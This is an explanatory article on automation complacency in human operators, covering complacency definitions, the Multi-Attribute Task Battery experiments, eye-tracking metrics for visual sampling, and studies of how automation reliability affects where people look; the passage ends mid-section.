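# Visual sampling of automated displays as evidence of complacency and missed failures

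## What is automation complacency, and why study where operators look?

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by the person who is supposed to supervise it. The term comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In the usual account, an operator looks at a system less often after it has worked well for a long time, then notices a failure late or not at all. Researchers have applied the term to pilots and air traffic controllers, and more recently to drivers of cars that steer themselves.

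Much of this supervision is visual. The operator looks at a display from time to time to learn its state, which researchers call visual sampling. The sampling rate is the number of looks per unit of time. An eye tracker can record the looks directly, but the early research counted missed failures instead, and much of the later argument about complacency stems from that choice.

### Supervising a system that can miss things

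A pilot who holds altitude by hand looks at the altimeter because the next movement of the controls depends on the reading. Once an autopilot holds the altitude, nothing in the task forces the pilot to look. The pilot's remaining work is supervisory monitoring, which means checking that the automation is working and stepping in when it is not.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects incident reports from people who work in aviation, printed an example in its newsletter issue *No Place for Complacency* (2017). The pilot of a business jet had clearance to cross a point on the arrival route at 14,000 feet. He set that altitude and left the descent to the autopilot. While the other pilot was in the lavatory, he read the airport information and reviewed the arrival. The aircraft descended through 14,000 feet, and the altimeter showed 13,300 when he next looked. He blamed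 complacency, because in his many years with this equipment the automation had always done what he set it up to do. He may be right, but he was also alone on the flight deck and reading material that a pilot needs before landing, so being busy could also explain why he missed the altitude.

Larger sets of incident reports have the same ambiguity. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem. Jones and Endsley attributed these failures most often to distraction by another task, and less often to over-reliance on automation, which they counted as a separate category.

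An automated monitor, such as a program that checks gauges and warns of abnormal readings, can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong or miss a real event. A false alarm brings the operator to the display, though frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore the warning. After a miss, the operator will find the problem only by looking at the display without being prompted. Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, report that earlier research on alerting systems found false alarms more troublesome than misses. For systems that advise on decisions, they associate incorrect advice with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, and missing advice with complacency. Complacency experiments are therefore mostly about misses, and usually about silent failures, which come with no warning.

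### Definitions of complacency

The 1976 ASRS coding manual, a guide for classifying incident reports, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...". Earl Wiener, who called for research on complacency in 1981, defined it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Prinzel (2002) quotes both definitions in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* and adds that researchers agree the problem is serious but have little consensus on what complacency is or how best to measure it.

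Both definitions are hard to use because they describe a state of mind. An investigator cannot observe a low index of suspicion and has to infer it, often from the failure it is supposed to explain, which makes the explanation circular. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists overconfidence, contentment and loss of situation awareness (knowledge of what is going on around one) among the things that authors have equated with complacency. It also relays the criticism that complacency is a "folk model", a popular notion so loosely defined that people can find it wherever they look.

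The word "unjustified" in the ASRS definition is also hard to apply. An operator who assumes a system is fine because it has been fine the last thousand times has some justification. We can call the assumption unjustified only if we know how much checking was warranted, given the system's record.

Later definitions focus on behaviour. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) describe monitoring failures as one possible result of "misuse", their term for over-reliance on automation. *Automation induced complacency potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, describes complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the most careful treatment in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They draw three features from the various definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, does so less than some standard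 requires, and performs visibly worse as a result, usually by missing a failure or responding late.

In principle, a researcher can measure all of this by recording how operators monitor, determining how much monitoring was needed, and counting the failures they missed or caught late. The first experiments included only the count of missed or late-caught failures.

### An early study that found little

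In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had forty university students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to compare altitude figures repeatedly to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half of the students did this unaided. For the other half, a computer aid announced such pairs, but the experimenters warned these students that the aid would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of their task. The aid missed two pairs per student, one during the first half hour and one near the end. About 24 pairs appeared in each session, so the aid caught roughly 92 percent of them.

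Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided group to depend on the aid and miss more, increasingly so as the session went on, but this did not happen. The aided group was slower to catch the early miss, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1 for the unaided group. On the late miss, the aided group averaged 26.0 seconds against 23.9, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

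The study also included a crude measure of how actively students scanned the screen. Occasionally an aircraft's altitude figures turned into three Xs, which anyone would see on reaching that part of the screen, and students had to report the change. Their reporting times did not rise over the two hours and did not differ between the groups. Thackray and Touchstone were cautious about the study's results because they suspected that the students took their role seriously after hearing that they were the backup, and because real systems would fail far more rarely. With two misses per student, the experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate effect.

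Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) returned to the question in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. According to Prinzel, they thought the students in the earlier experiment had avoided complacency because the session was short and monitoring was their only task. Pilots who report complacency are usually doing several things at once, so the new experiment needed other tasks to compete for the operator's attention.

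### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The competing tasks came from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation from NASA that runs on a desktop computer. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes the original version. The tasks resemble what aircrew do in flight, but people with no flying experience can learn them, and the experimenter can automate some of them.

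The screen has a separate window for each task. The system monitoring task, at the upper left, has two warning lights and four vertical gauges. The pointer of each gauge normally wavers within one unit of the centre. Occasionally a pointer starts to waver around a position one unit higher or lower, and the operator must press the key for that gauge. If the operator doesn't, the pointer returns to normal after a set time and the event is a miss. The tracking task, in the upper middle, requires the operator to use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window.

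In the resource management task, the operator manages fuel in six tanks connected by eight pumps, and must keep the two main tanks at 2,500 units each while they drain, by default, at 800 units a minute. Pumps sometimes fail. In the communications task, the operator listens through headphones for a particular call sign and changes radio frequencies when instructed. A scheduling window shows when tracking and communications will need attention over the next eight minutes.

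The layout suits research on visual sampling. A shifted pointer is a small, silent change in one corner of the screen, so operators have to look at the gauges to find it, and each look takes their eyes off the joystick target and the fuel tanks. The battery is still in use. NASA distributes a newer version, *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, and Vogl and colleagues (2024) describe another that keeps the same four main tasks.

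### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman and his collaborators used three of the tasks. People always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, and software always monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method most fully and covers 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The 1993 paper covers 40 people in two experiments.

In each ten-minute block, sixteen gauge malfunctions occurred at unpredictable times. When the software detected one, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, the pointer stayed off centre, and the operator had ten seconds to notice and press the key. The experimenters told operators to focus on tracking and fuel management, but also warned them that the gauge automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise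 it and deal with whatever it missed.

The experimenters varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught. For some participants, reliability was constant, either high at 87.5 percent (14 of 16, leaving two per block for the operator) or low at 56.25 percent (9 of 16, leaving seven). For the rest, it was variable, switching between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives the low level as 52 percent, but the 1992 report and Prinzel both give 56.25, which matches 9 of 16.

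The reason for comparing constant with variable reliability came from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which is that people form a view of something when they first encounter it and stop questioning it if later encounters look the same. If so, automation whose reliability stays the same in every block should breed complacency even if it is rather poor, while automation whose reliability varies should not.

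Consistent with this, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. After the fourth block, the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80 percent of the automation failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Over the whole experiment, detection was about 33 percent under constant reliability and 82 percent under variable reliability, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. When the experimenters switched off the gauge automation for the last twenty minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

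Among people whose automation had constant reliability, whether it caught 56.25 or 87.5 percent of the malfunctions made no significant difference to their monitoring. The experiment is therefore evidence that consistency matters, but it does not support the common summary that people monitor worse the more reliable a system is. The variable-reliability group detected more failures than the constant-reliability group and did equally well at tracking and fuel management, which suggests that the constant-reliability group could have caught more failures without doing much worse at those tasks.

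In the second experiment, monitoring the gauges was people's only task, and detection was nearly perfect whether reliability was constant or variable. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them only when they had other things to do. This also helps explain the puzzling result from Thackray and Touchstone's students, who had only one screen to watch. Their session is unlikely to have been too short, since Parasuraman and colleagues found their effect after about 20 minutes.

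### What a missed failure leaves open

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that they had the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. They had shown a large effect on performance, but they recorded key presses, tracking error and fuel levels, not eye movements, so they had to infer complacency from the missed failures.

The same detection rate can result from looking rarely or from looking often but failing to recognise failures. Each failure stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Suppose one person glances at the gauges once every 30 seconds and recognises any failure that is there. About one failure in three will coincide with a glance, so this person will detect about 33 percent. Suppose another person glances every ten seconds, so that every failure coincides with a glance, but fails to recognise two out of three. This person will also detect about 33 percent.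 The equal scores on tracking and fuel management do not show how often people looked either, because a few extra glances at the gauges might not measurably affect performance on those tasks.

Later researchers repeated the experiment with an eye tracker for this reason. They and others have looked for evidence of three claims, which people tend to conflate when they use the word complacency.

- **People look less.** Operators sample an automated display less often than they would if they did the task by hand, or if the automation were less dependable. This is a claim about behaviour, and eye-movement records can test it with no failure in sight.
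- **Looking less causes misses.** Operators overlook failures because their eyes were elsewhere. To support this, a study has to connect the looking of particular people, preferably around the moment of a particular failure, with whether they caught it. A group that looks less and also misses more is weaker evidence, since tiredness or a heavy workload could produce both.
- **People look less than they should.** Operators fall short of the sampling rate that their goals and the costs of a miss would justify. Eye movements alone cannot establish this, and neither can a missed failure, because someone who divides attention sensibly among several tasks will still miss a failure now and then. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected on these grounds that researchers had been calling operators complacent without first working out how often they ought to have looked.

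## How is looking at an automated display measured?

Researchers could use an eye tracker to tell apart the two imagined people above who each detect about a third of the failures. But the tracker records only where the eyes point, many times a second. Researchers then have to turn those points into looks at particular displays, and how they do this can change how much a person seems to have looked.

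### From camera images to fixations

Most modern eye trackers film the eyes and work out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil. The researcher first has the person look at targets in known positions, which calibrates the tracker so that it can relate gaze direction to the screen. The tracker then records gaze samples, each consisting of a time and a pair of screen coordinates. A sampling frequency of 250 hertz (Hz) means 250 samples a second.

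The eye pauses on one spot for a few tenths of a second, which is a fixation, and then jumps to the next, which is a saccade. Software finds the fixations in one of two main ways. The dispersion method looks for samples that stay close together. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* gives the usual formula for the spread of a run of samples:

D = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

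If the dispersion D of a run of gaze samples stays below a threshold, commonly 0.5 to 1 degree of visual angle, for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, the run counts as a fixation. (One degree is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away.) The velocity method computes the speed of the eye between successive samples and groups neighbouring slow samples into fixations. *eSEE-d*, a dataset on eye movements and emotion, used a speed threshold of 45 degrees a second and a minimum fixation duration of 55 milliseconds.

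These thresholds affect the results. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* describes how Shic and colleagues varied the dispersion threshold on recordings of people viewing faces and blocks of colour. The average fixation was longer on faces when the threshold was below 3 degrees, but longer on the blocks when it was above 3 degrees. This is an extreme case, because specialists recommend a threshold below 3 degrees for adults. Head-mounted trackers add another difficulty, because the eye moves in its socket when someone turns their head while still looking at an instrument. *Strategies for enhancing automatic fixation detection in head-mounted eye tracking* tested detection methods using a score from 0 to 1 that drops for missed and false fixations. The best methods scored 0.90 on static recordings and 0.74 on dynamic ones.

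These problems affect research on complacency less than, for example, research on reading. Researchers studying complacency mostly measure whether and when the gaze reached a display, and merging two neighbouring fixations does not change that. A low sampling frequency also matters less. At 30 Hz the samples are 33 milliseconds apart, which is coarse for timing a 100-millisecond fixation but makes almost no difference to the measurement of a ten-second gap between looks. Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, also treat the importance of sampling frequency as depending on what a study measures.

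### Assigning fixations to displays

The researcher next draws an area of interest around each display, and software checks which area contains each fixation. The MATB might have one area each for the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel tanks. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* (Hooge, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling fixations that land in no area as "none" and those outside the screen as "offscreen", so that they stay in the record.

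Even accurate eye trackers are off by about half a degree, or 5 millimetres at 60 centimetres, so an area of interest that fits a gauge tightly will miss some looks at it. Hooge and colleagues advise adding a margin at least as wide as the tracker's error. That is harder with head-worn trackers. *Effects of Object Height and AOI Margins on Gaze Measures* (Suzuki, Isobe and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations of one such model that found errors of 1.4 to 2.4 degrees, or 15 to 25 millimetres at the same distance. On a crowded screen, margins that wide run into neighbouring displays, and a fixation in the overlap could belong to either display. Hooge and colleagues advise against overlapping areas and suggest coarse areas where the research question allows them. For example, a researcher who only wants to know whether people looked at the gauges can put all four in one area.

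Suzuki and colleagues measured how adding a margin around each area changes the results. Ten people wearing an eye tracker copied a model made of toy bricks, and the researchers analysed the same 4,798 fixations with different areas. Adding a 19-millimetre margin, which matched the error they had measured, raised the median share of time on the copy's area by 7.1 percentage points and cut the share of time assigned to no area by 14.5 points. In another comparison, widening the areas to 40 millimetres assigned only 0.81 points more time but raised the share of gaze that fell within more than one area from 0.0 to 13.1 percent.

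These were solid objects on a table, and the numbers would differ for a flat screen. Still, if two laboratories' figures for the same display differ by several points, the entire difference may come from how they drew the areas. Comparing groups within one study is safer, since the areas are the same for everyone. Hooge and colleagues suggest rerunning the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas to see whether the conclusion holds.

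### Common metrics

Once fixations are assigned, the remaining steps are arithmetic. Suppose a record lasts T seconds and contains F fixations on a display, with durations f₁ to f_F. These fixations make up n visits, which are unbroken stays of the gaze in the display's area. Visit i lasts from time sᵢ to time eᵢ.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fixation count | F |
| Fixation rate | F / T |
| Mean fixation duration | (f₁ + … + f_F) / F |
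| Dwell time per visit | eᵢ − sᵢ |
| Percentage dwell time | 100 × (sum of all eᵢ − sᵢ) / T |
| Mean time between fixations | (sum of all sᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (n − 1) |
| Time to first fixation after a failure | start of the first visit after the failure − start of the failure |

Time to first fixation is zero if the person is already looking at the display when the failure starts. If they never look again, it is undefined, and the analyst has to report such cases separately instead of dropping them. *The area-of-interest problem in eyetracking research* points out that dwell time per visit is also undefined for someone who never looks at the area, so a person who ignores a display completely does not lower the average.

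The name "mean time between fixations" is misleading. The time the gaze spends away from the display is what matters for sampling, so the formula above counts gaps between visits. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman (2023) call the time between fixations on an area of interest (AoI) "AoI neglect latency". They note that the ideal rate of looking varies with the phase of flight, because some readings change faster than others.

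### A worked example

Suppose three operators each work at the MATB for 60 seconds. Operator A looks at the gauges twelve times, for half a second each, starting at 2.5 seconds and then every five seconds. Operator B looks four times for 1.5 seconds each, starting at 4, 20.5, 37 and 53.5 seconds. Operator C also looks four times for 1.5 seconds, but starts at 4, 10.5, 17 and 53.5 seconds. Every fixation lasts half a second, so each of the longer looks contains three. (The example ignores the brief saccades between them.)

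| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean fixation duration | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Percentage dwell time | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Number of visits | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Dwell time per visit | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Mean time between fixations | 4.5 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Longest gap | 4.5 s | 15 s | 35 s |
| Time to first fixation after a failure at 24 s | 3.5 s | 13 s | 29.5 s |
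| Share of ten-second failures missed | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The operators have identical results on the first three measures. A researcher who reported only percentage dwell time would conclude that they monitored the gauges equally, although A returned to them three times as often. If a program averaged the time between all successive fixations, including those within one visit, as the gap metric's name literally implies, B's average would be 4.1 seconds and B would seem to sample more often than A.

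The last row of the table assumes that a failure stays visible for ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, that it may start at any moment in the first 50 seconds, and that one look is always enough to spot it. An operator then misses a failure only if it starts and ends within a single gap. If a gap lasts g seconds and the failure is visible for v seconds, the operator misses failures that start during the first g − v seconds of the gap. Gaps shorter than v do no harm. The share missed is therefore

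(sum of g − v over all gaps longer than v) / (T − v)

Each of B's three gaps exceeds ten seconds by five, so B misses failures that start during 15 of the 50 seconds, or 30 percent. C has two gaps of five seconds, which cause no misses, and one of 35 seconds, so it misses failures that start during 25 of the 50 seconds, or 50 percent. Both have an average gap of 15 seconds, but C misses more because its short gaps lower the average without reducing the number of failures missed during the long one.

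For a failure that is visible for only a few seconds, the gaps between looks are the measure to examine, and their whole distribution is more informative than their mean. The longest acceptable gap depends on how long the failure stays on the screen. If it stayed there for 40 seconds, all three operators would catch it.

The analyst also has to count the unfinished gap at the end of a record to notice that someone has stopped looking. If C had never looked back after the third look, the two completed gaps would each be five seconds long, and C's mean gap would be five seconds, close to A's.

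### Glances and the road ahead

Driving researchers usually measure glances. *Road vehicles* (2013), a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a glance as keeping the gaze within an area of interest, possibly over several fixations. This is the same as a visit in the formulas above. The draft excludes "fly-throughs", such as when a driver's eyes cross a display projected on the windscreen while moving from the road to the instrument panel. If the tracker records the eyes on the display for less than 120 milliseconds, that does not count as a fixation.

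Two common driving metrics treat the road as the display that needs sampling. Total eyes-off-road time is the sum of the durations of all glances away from the road during a task. Percent road centre is the share of time in which the driver looks at the road ahead. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, computed it from video as

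100 × (frames with gaze on the forward road) / (frames with known gaze direction)

Both metrics, like percentage dwell time, can hide long gaps. Six two-second glances at a phone and one twelve-second glance add up to the same time looking away from the road. The US road safety agency's guidelines for in-car devices therefore limit each glance to two seconds and the total to twelve, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Releases Guidelines to Minimize Distracted Driving* (2013).

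Percent road centre has a further weakness, which is that drivers sometimes need to look away from the road straight ahead. In *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) note that the metric may count a driver who looks left into an approaching bend as looking off the road. They propose classifying glances by purpose instead. The analyst lists the places a driver must check in a given situation, such as both arms of a crossing road, and then determines whether the driver checked them in time. This comes closer to measuring inattention, but a person must judge why the driver looked somewhere. Ahlström and colleagues also concede that there is no straightforward way to determine when a driver has looked enough.

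### Lost data, human coders and time windows

Eye trackers lose the eyes when people blink or turn away. In the MATB, an operator who looks down to find a key on the keyboard may leave a gap in the data of a second or more. *A multimodal dataset for various forms of distracted driving* reports about 20 percent missing samples even on simulator drives without physical distractions, and attributes them to drivers looking away from the screen or closing their eyes. Missing samples are thus concentrated when the person was not looking at the display.

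Lost tracking data affects any percentage. If an operator spends 6 of 60 seconds on the gauges and the tracker loses 12 seconds, the gauges received 10 percent of the total time but 12.5 percent of the tracked time. Pipkorn and colleagues' formula divides by tracked time. Lost data can affect the gaps between looks even more. If the tracker misses one of operator A's looks, percentage dwell time falls from 10 to about 9 percent, but the longest gap more than doubles, from 4.5 to 9.5 seconds. A researcher should check that the tracker was working during a long gap before treating it as neglect.

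Dunn and colleagues list twelve items that every eye-tracking study should report, including calibration, measurement uncertainty, processing steps and data loss. A 250 Hz tracker that delivers only 225 usable samples a second, for example, has lost 10 percent of its data. The checklist builds on a longer review that its journal retracted in January 2024 (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*), although the group behind the checklist chose the items by vote. The checklist has no separate item for areas of interest, and Hooge and colleagues find that many studies give too little detail about how they drew theirs.

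Some researchers have people code video of the face by hand instead of using an eye tracker. Pipkorn and colleagues did this for drivers on public roads, assigning every tenth of a second to one of nine categories, including "unknown". A human coder can often tell roughly where a driver is looking when a tracker has lost the pupil. But this is slow work. Hooge and colleagues cite a study that needed nine minutes of coding for each minute of data from eye-tracking glasses. Hand coding is also subjective. In another study they cite, coders were more likely to assign a fixation to a person than to an object equally far from it. Automatic coding also produces errors, and the current driving standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), includes a check on 5 percent of the data and a measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa, which accounts for chance matches.

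The researcher must also choose the period over which to compute a metric. An average over a ten-minute block describes someone's general habits but may reveal little about the ten seconds when a failure was on the screen. Even a short window can hide rapid changes in gaze. After drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' study received a request to take back control of the car, their median percent road centre over the next six seconds was 34 percent. One second after the request, however, only 8 percent of gaze was on the road, because drivers had turned to the instrument panel.

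In *Eye movement indicators for successful failure detection*, Hasse and Bruder found that operators who detected automation failures moved their eyes differently from those who missed them, but that the relevant metrics depended on the time frame around the failure. If the measurement window runs past the moment of detection, detectors will show more dwell time on the display even if they had sampled it no more often beforehand, because people look at a failure once they have spotted it. To find out whether looking leads to detection, researchers have to use the period before the failure or stop counting when the operator responds.

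### What gaze cannot show

People also see things they do not look at. In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy city junctions and then pick out pictures of the road users they had met. The drivers recognised 18 percent of the road users that had never come within 10 degrees of their gaze. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and the test came a minute after the junction, so it measured memory as well as sight. But the researchers found that gaze did not predict which road users a driver would recognise. Ahlström and colleagues say that, outside the laboratory, no method can directly measure what drivers take in through peripheral vision.

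How directly an operator must look at an automated display to notice a failure depends on what the failure looks like. A red light may catch the eye from across the screen, but a small shift in one of four similar gauges is probably much harder to notice because of crowding. Crowding makes an object harder to identify when similar objects surround it, and the effect grows with distance from the point of fixation. Hooge and colleagues describe a simple test that a researcher could use on a gauge. The observer's eyes follow the tip of a pen as it moves away from the target, and the observer says when the target is no longer recognisable. Repeating this in several directions gives a rough outline of the region where the observer can look and still recognise the target.

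The opposite error is to assume that people take in whatever they fixate. Mumaw and Billman argue against this assumption for pilots, prompted by trainers' growing use of eye tracking to judge how well crews monitor their instruments. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about a holiday or working out a complicated radio clearance. Pilots may also miss something in plain view because they expect to see something else. Mumaw and Billman cite the crash of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check before take-off did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position. Or a pilot may see a reading without understanding it. In an experiment by Sarter and colleagues, nine of the 16 pilots who left an unsuitable autopilot mode in place had fixated the label showing that mode.

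Gaze is better evidence of what someone missed than of what they noticed. A pilot who never looked near a small, silent indicator while it showed a fault almost certainly did not see the fault there, but a pilot who did look may or may not have noticed it.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other measures. They consider the right control action perhaps the best of these, since a pilot who corrects a wrong mode has very likely seen and understood it. They also suggest recording what pilots say to each other, testing what they know about the system, and briefly hiding the display to ask for a current value. Hiding the display could be a problem in a complacency experiment, because people who expect such questions have a new reason to keep looking.

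## Do people look less at automation that is more reliable?

According to Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, Parasuraman and colleagues watched their participants' eyes only informally, on video, in their 1993 experiment. Parasuraman's team noticed no systematic difference in scanning between people whose automation had constant reliability and people whose automation had variable reliability, but said they might have missed a small one. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment in 2004 with an eye tracker and found a large difference.

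### The 1993 experiment with an eye tracker

Bagheri and Jamieson recruited 24 people who had never used the MATB. They chose this number with a power analysis, which used the 1993 data to estimate how many people they needed to detect an effect of a given size. Each person trained for ten minutes and then did twelve ten-minute blocks in four half-hour sessions. As in 1993, they did the tracking and fuel management by hand while software monitored the gauges for sixteen malfunctions per block, and they had ten seconds to catch any that the software failed to correct. Nobody told them about the failures they missed.

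The reliability levels also came from the 1993 study. The software corrected 87.5 percent of malfunctions in every block for six people and 56.25 percent for another six. For the other twelve, it alternated between the two levels, with half of them starting at the high level. The eye tracker recorded gaze 30 times a second. The main gaze measure was the mean time between fixations on the gauges.

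People with constant, highly reliable software left longer gaps between looks than any other group. The test result was F(3,20) = 34.60, with p below 0.0001. F compares the differences between groups with the differences among people in the same group, and would be around 1 if reliability made no difference. It can be converted into the share of the variation between people that goes with their group:

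3 × 34.60 / (3 × 34.60 + 20) = 0.84

An effect of 84 percent is very large for psychology, partly because each person's score averages many minutes of looking, which removes much of the noise. The analysis also used the logarithm of the gaps to reduce the influence of a few very long ones, so the figure does not translate directly into seconds. With six people in each group, the true size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

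Only the constant 87.5 percent group looked less often than the others. The gaps between looks in the constant 56.25 percent group did not differ significantly from those in the alternating groups, whose software corrected about 72 percent of malfunctions on average, so the result does not show that looking declines steadily as reliability rises. The alternating groups had 87.5 percent reliability in half of their blocks, yet looked more often overall than the constant 87.5 percent group. Recent poor performance may therefore keep people looking after the software improves.

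The detection scores followed the same pattern, with the constant 87.5 percent group catching the fewest failures. In the 1993 study, however, the two constant groups had done about equally badly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that a difference in procedure caused the discrepancy, because they could not find every detail of the original. One possible cause is that the 1993 participants were told to focus on tracking and fuel management, whereas the replication's instructions treated all three tasks as equally important.

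### Changes over time

In the constant 87.5 percent group, the average gap grew over the first three blocks, then shrank towards that of the other groups from the fourth block on. Bagheri and Jamieson counted this as evidence against the usual account of complacency, in which people look less and less as they gain experience of reliable automation. They suggested that the change came from the group's confidence in its own monitoring, which was the lowest of any group. Its members knew that the software was imperfect but saw few failures, so they may have concluded that they were missing some.

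The evidence for this reversal is much weaker than for the overall difference. The interaction between reliability and block was not significant, so the experiment did not establish that the groups changed differently across blocks. The gaze data also seem incomplete. Bagheri and Jamieson's correlation between gaps and detection uses 189 pairs of values, but 24 people over twelve blocks would give 288. If the missing values came mostly from people who seldom looked, or from late blocks, the average gap could have shrunk without anyone looking more often.

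A longer experiment, reported in 2022 by Avril, Cegarra and colleagues, found a steadier trend. People used an open-source version of the MATB for 90 minutes, with one of the three tasks automated at one of four reliability levels. They spent less and less time looking at the automated task when the automation always worked, and more and more when it never worked. Both trends were much weaker among people who had planned periods of manual control.

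People may look less at automation that never fails than at automation that is merely good, because they never find a failure that reminds them to check the gauges. In Bagheri and Jamieson's study, the group whose automation was a constant 87.5 percent reliable had a failure to find every five minutes on average, and finding one now and then could have reminded people to look.

### Alarms that miss faults

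The software in the replication corrected faults itself, whereas an alarm only signals them, and the operator still has to find the right gauge and press the key. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, tested a red warning light above the MATB gauges with 65 students in five groups of 13. The light gave no false alarms but missed some faults. In four of the groups, it caught 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 percent). The fifth group had no alarm. The experimenters told the students that the alarm was imperfect but not how imperfect.

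Over three blocks, the groups with the two most reliable alarms spent a small and stable share of their looking time on the gauges. The share was somewhat larger, but also stable, in the group whose alarm caught 75 percent of the faults. It rose considerably in the group whose alarm caught 68.75 percent and in the group without an alarm, and these two groups ended up watching the gauges about equally.

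The extra looking hurt performance on the tracking task. The 68.75 percent group began with the most accurate tracking of the five groups, but its tracking got worse while everyone else's improved, and by the last block all the groups were about equal. Onnasch and colleagues had included alarms near 70 percent reliability because Wickens and Dixon, in a review of 22 studies, had concluded that an aid stops being useful below about that level. In the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, the least reliable alarm did not reduce how much students looked, but students and alarm together still detected 91 percent of faults, compared with 73 percent for students without an alarm.

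While the alarm was silent, the groups differed in how much they looked at the gauges. Once the light came on, they all looked a similar amount. This fits Joachim Meyer's distinction between reliance (assuming all is well while an alarm is silent) and compliance (responding when it goes off). An alarm that misses faults gives people a reason to rely on it less, but no reason to ignore it when it goes off.

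The effect was modest. The difference in how the groups changed over time accounted for 14 percent of the relevant variation. The 84 percent in the replication describes an overall difference, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but nothing in the alarm experiment suggests an effect that large. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that the gauges' share of fixations, as opposed to fixation time, did not differ significantly with reliability. The students may therefore have changed how long they looked at the gauges more than how often. Neither measure gives the time between looks, where Bagheri and Jamieson found their effect.

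A flight simulation produced a similar pattern with different tasks. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for system failures. Three groups had a sound that warned of failures, and a fourth did not. The researchers described the two imperfect alerts as 60 percent reliable, but one mostly missed failures and the other mostly gave false alarms.

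| Alert | Percentage dwell time on the gauges |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 5.7% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% |

A perfect alert cut how much pilots looked at the gauges by more than half. They looked more with an alert that tended to miss failures than with no alert, although the evidence for this is weak (t = 1.71). Thirty-nine pilots took part, but the reported statistics imply that the gaze analysis included only about 30, or seven or eight per group. A single reliability percentage is also a poor guide to how much people look, because pilots looked significantly more with the imperfect alert whose errors were mostly misses than with the other imperfect alert. This makes sense because only their own checks could reveal a failure that the alert had missed.

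The effect of reliability also depends on what the automation does. In a 2021 study by Avril, Valéry and Navarro, 96 people did three MATB tasks. Automation could help with the monitoring task by supplying information or taking action, and each kind of help worked 0, 56.25, 87.5 or 100 percent of the time. People spent the least time looking at the monitoring task when the information was most reliable, but the reliability of the action had no effect on how long they looked.

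This seems to conflict with the replication, where the software took action. But in the 1993 design, the same software both turned on a red light and corrected the fault, so the reliability of the information and of the action varied together. If the replication did this too, its participants may have been responding to how well the software detected faults rather than how well it fixed them.

### Automating the tracking task

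In *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack automated the MATB tracking task instead of the gauges. Steering by hand in the tracking task needs constant attention, while the gauges need only an occasional look. All 48 participants worked under three conditions: manual tracking, automation that failed half the time, and automation that never failed.

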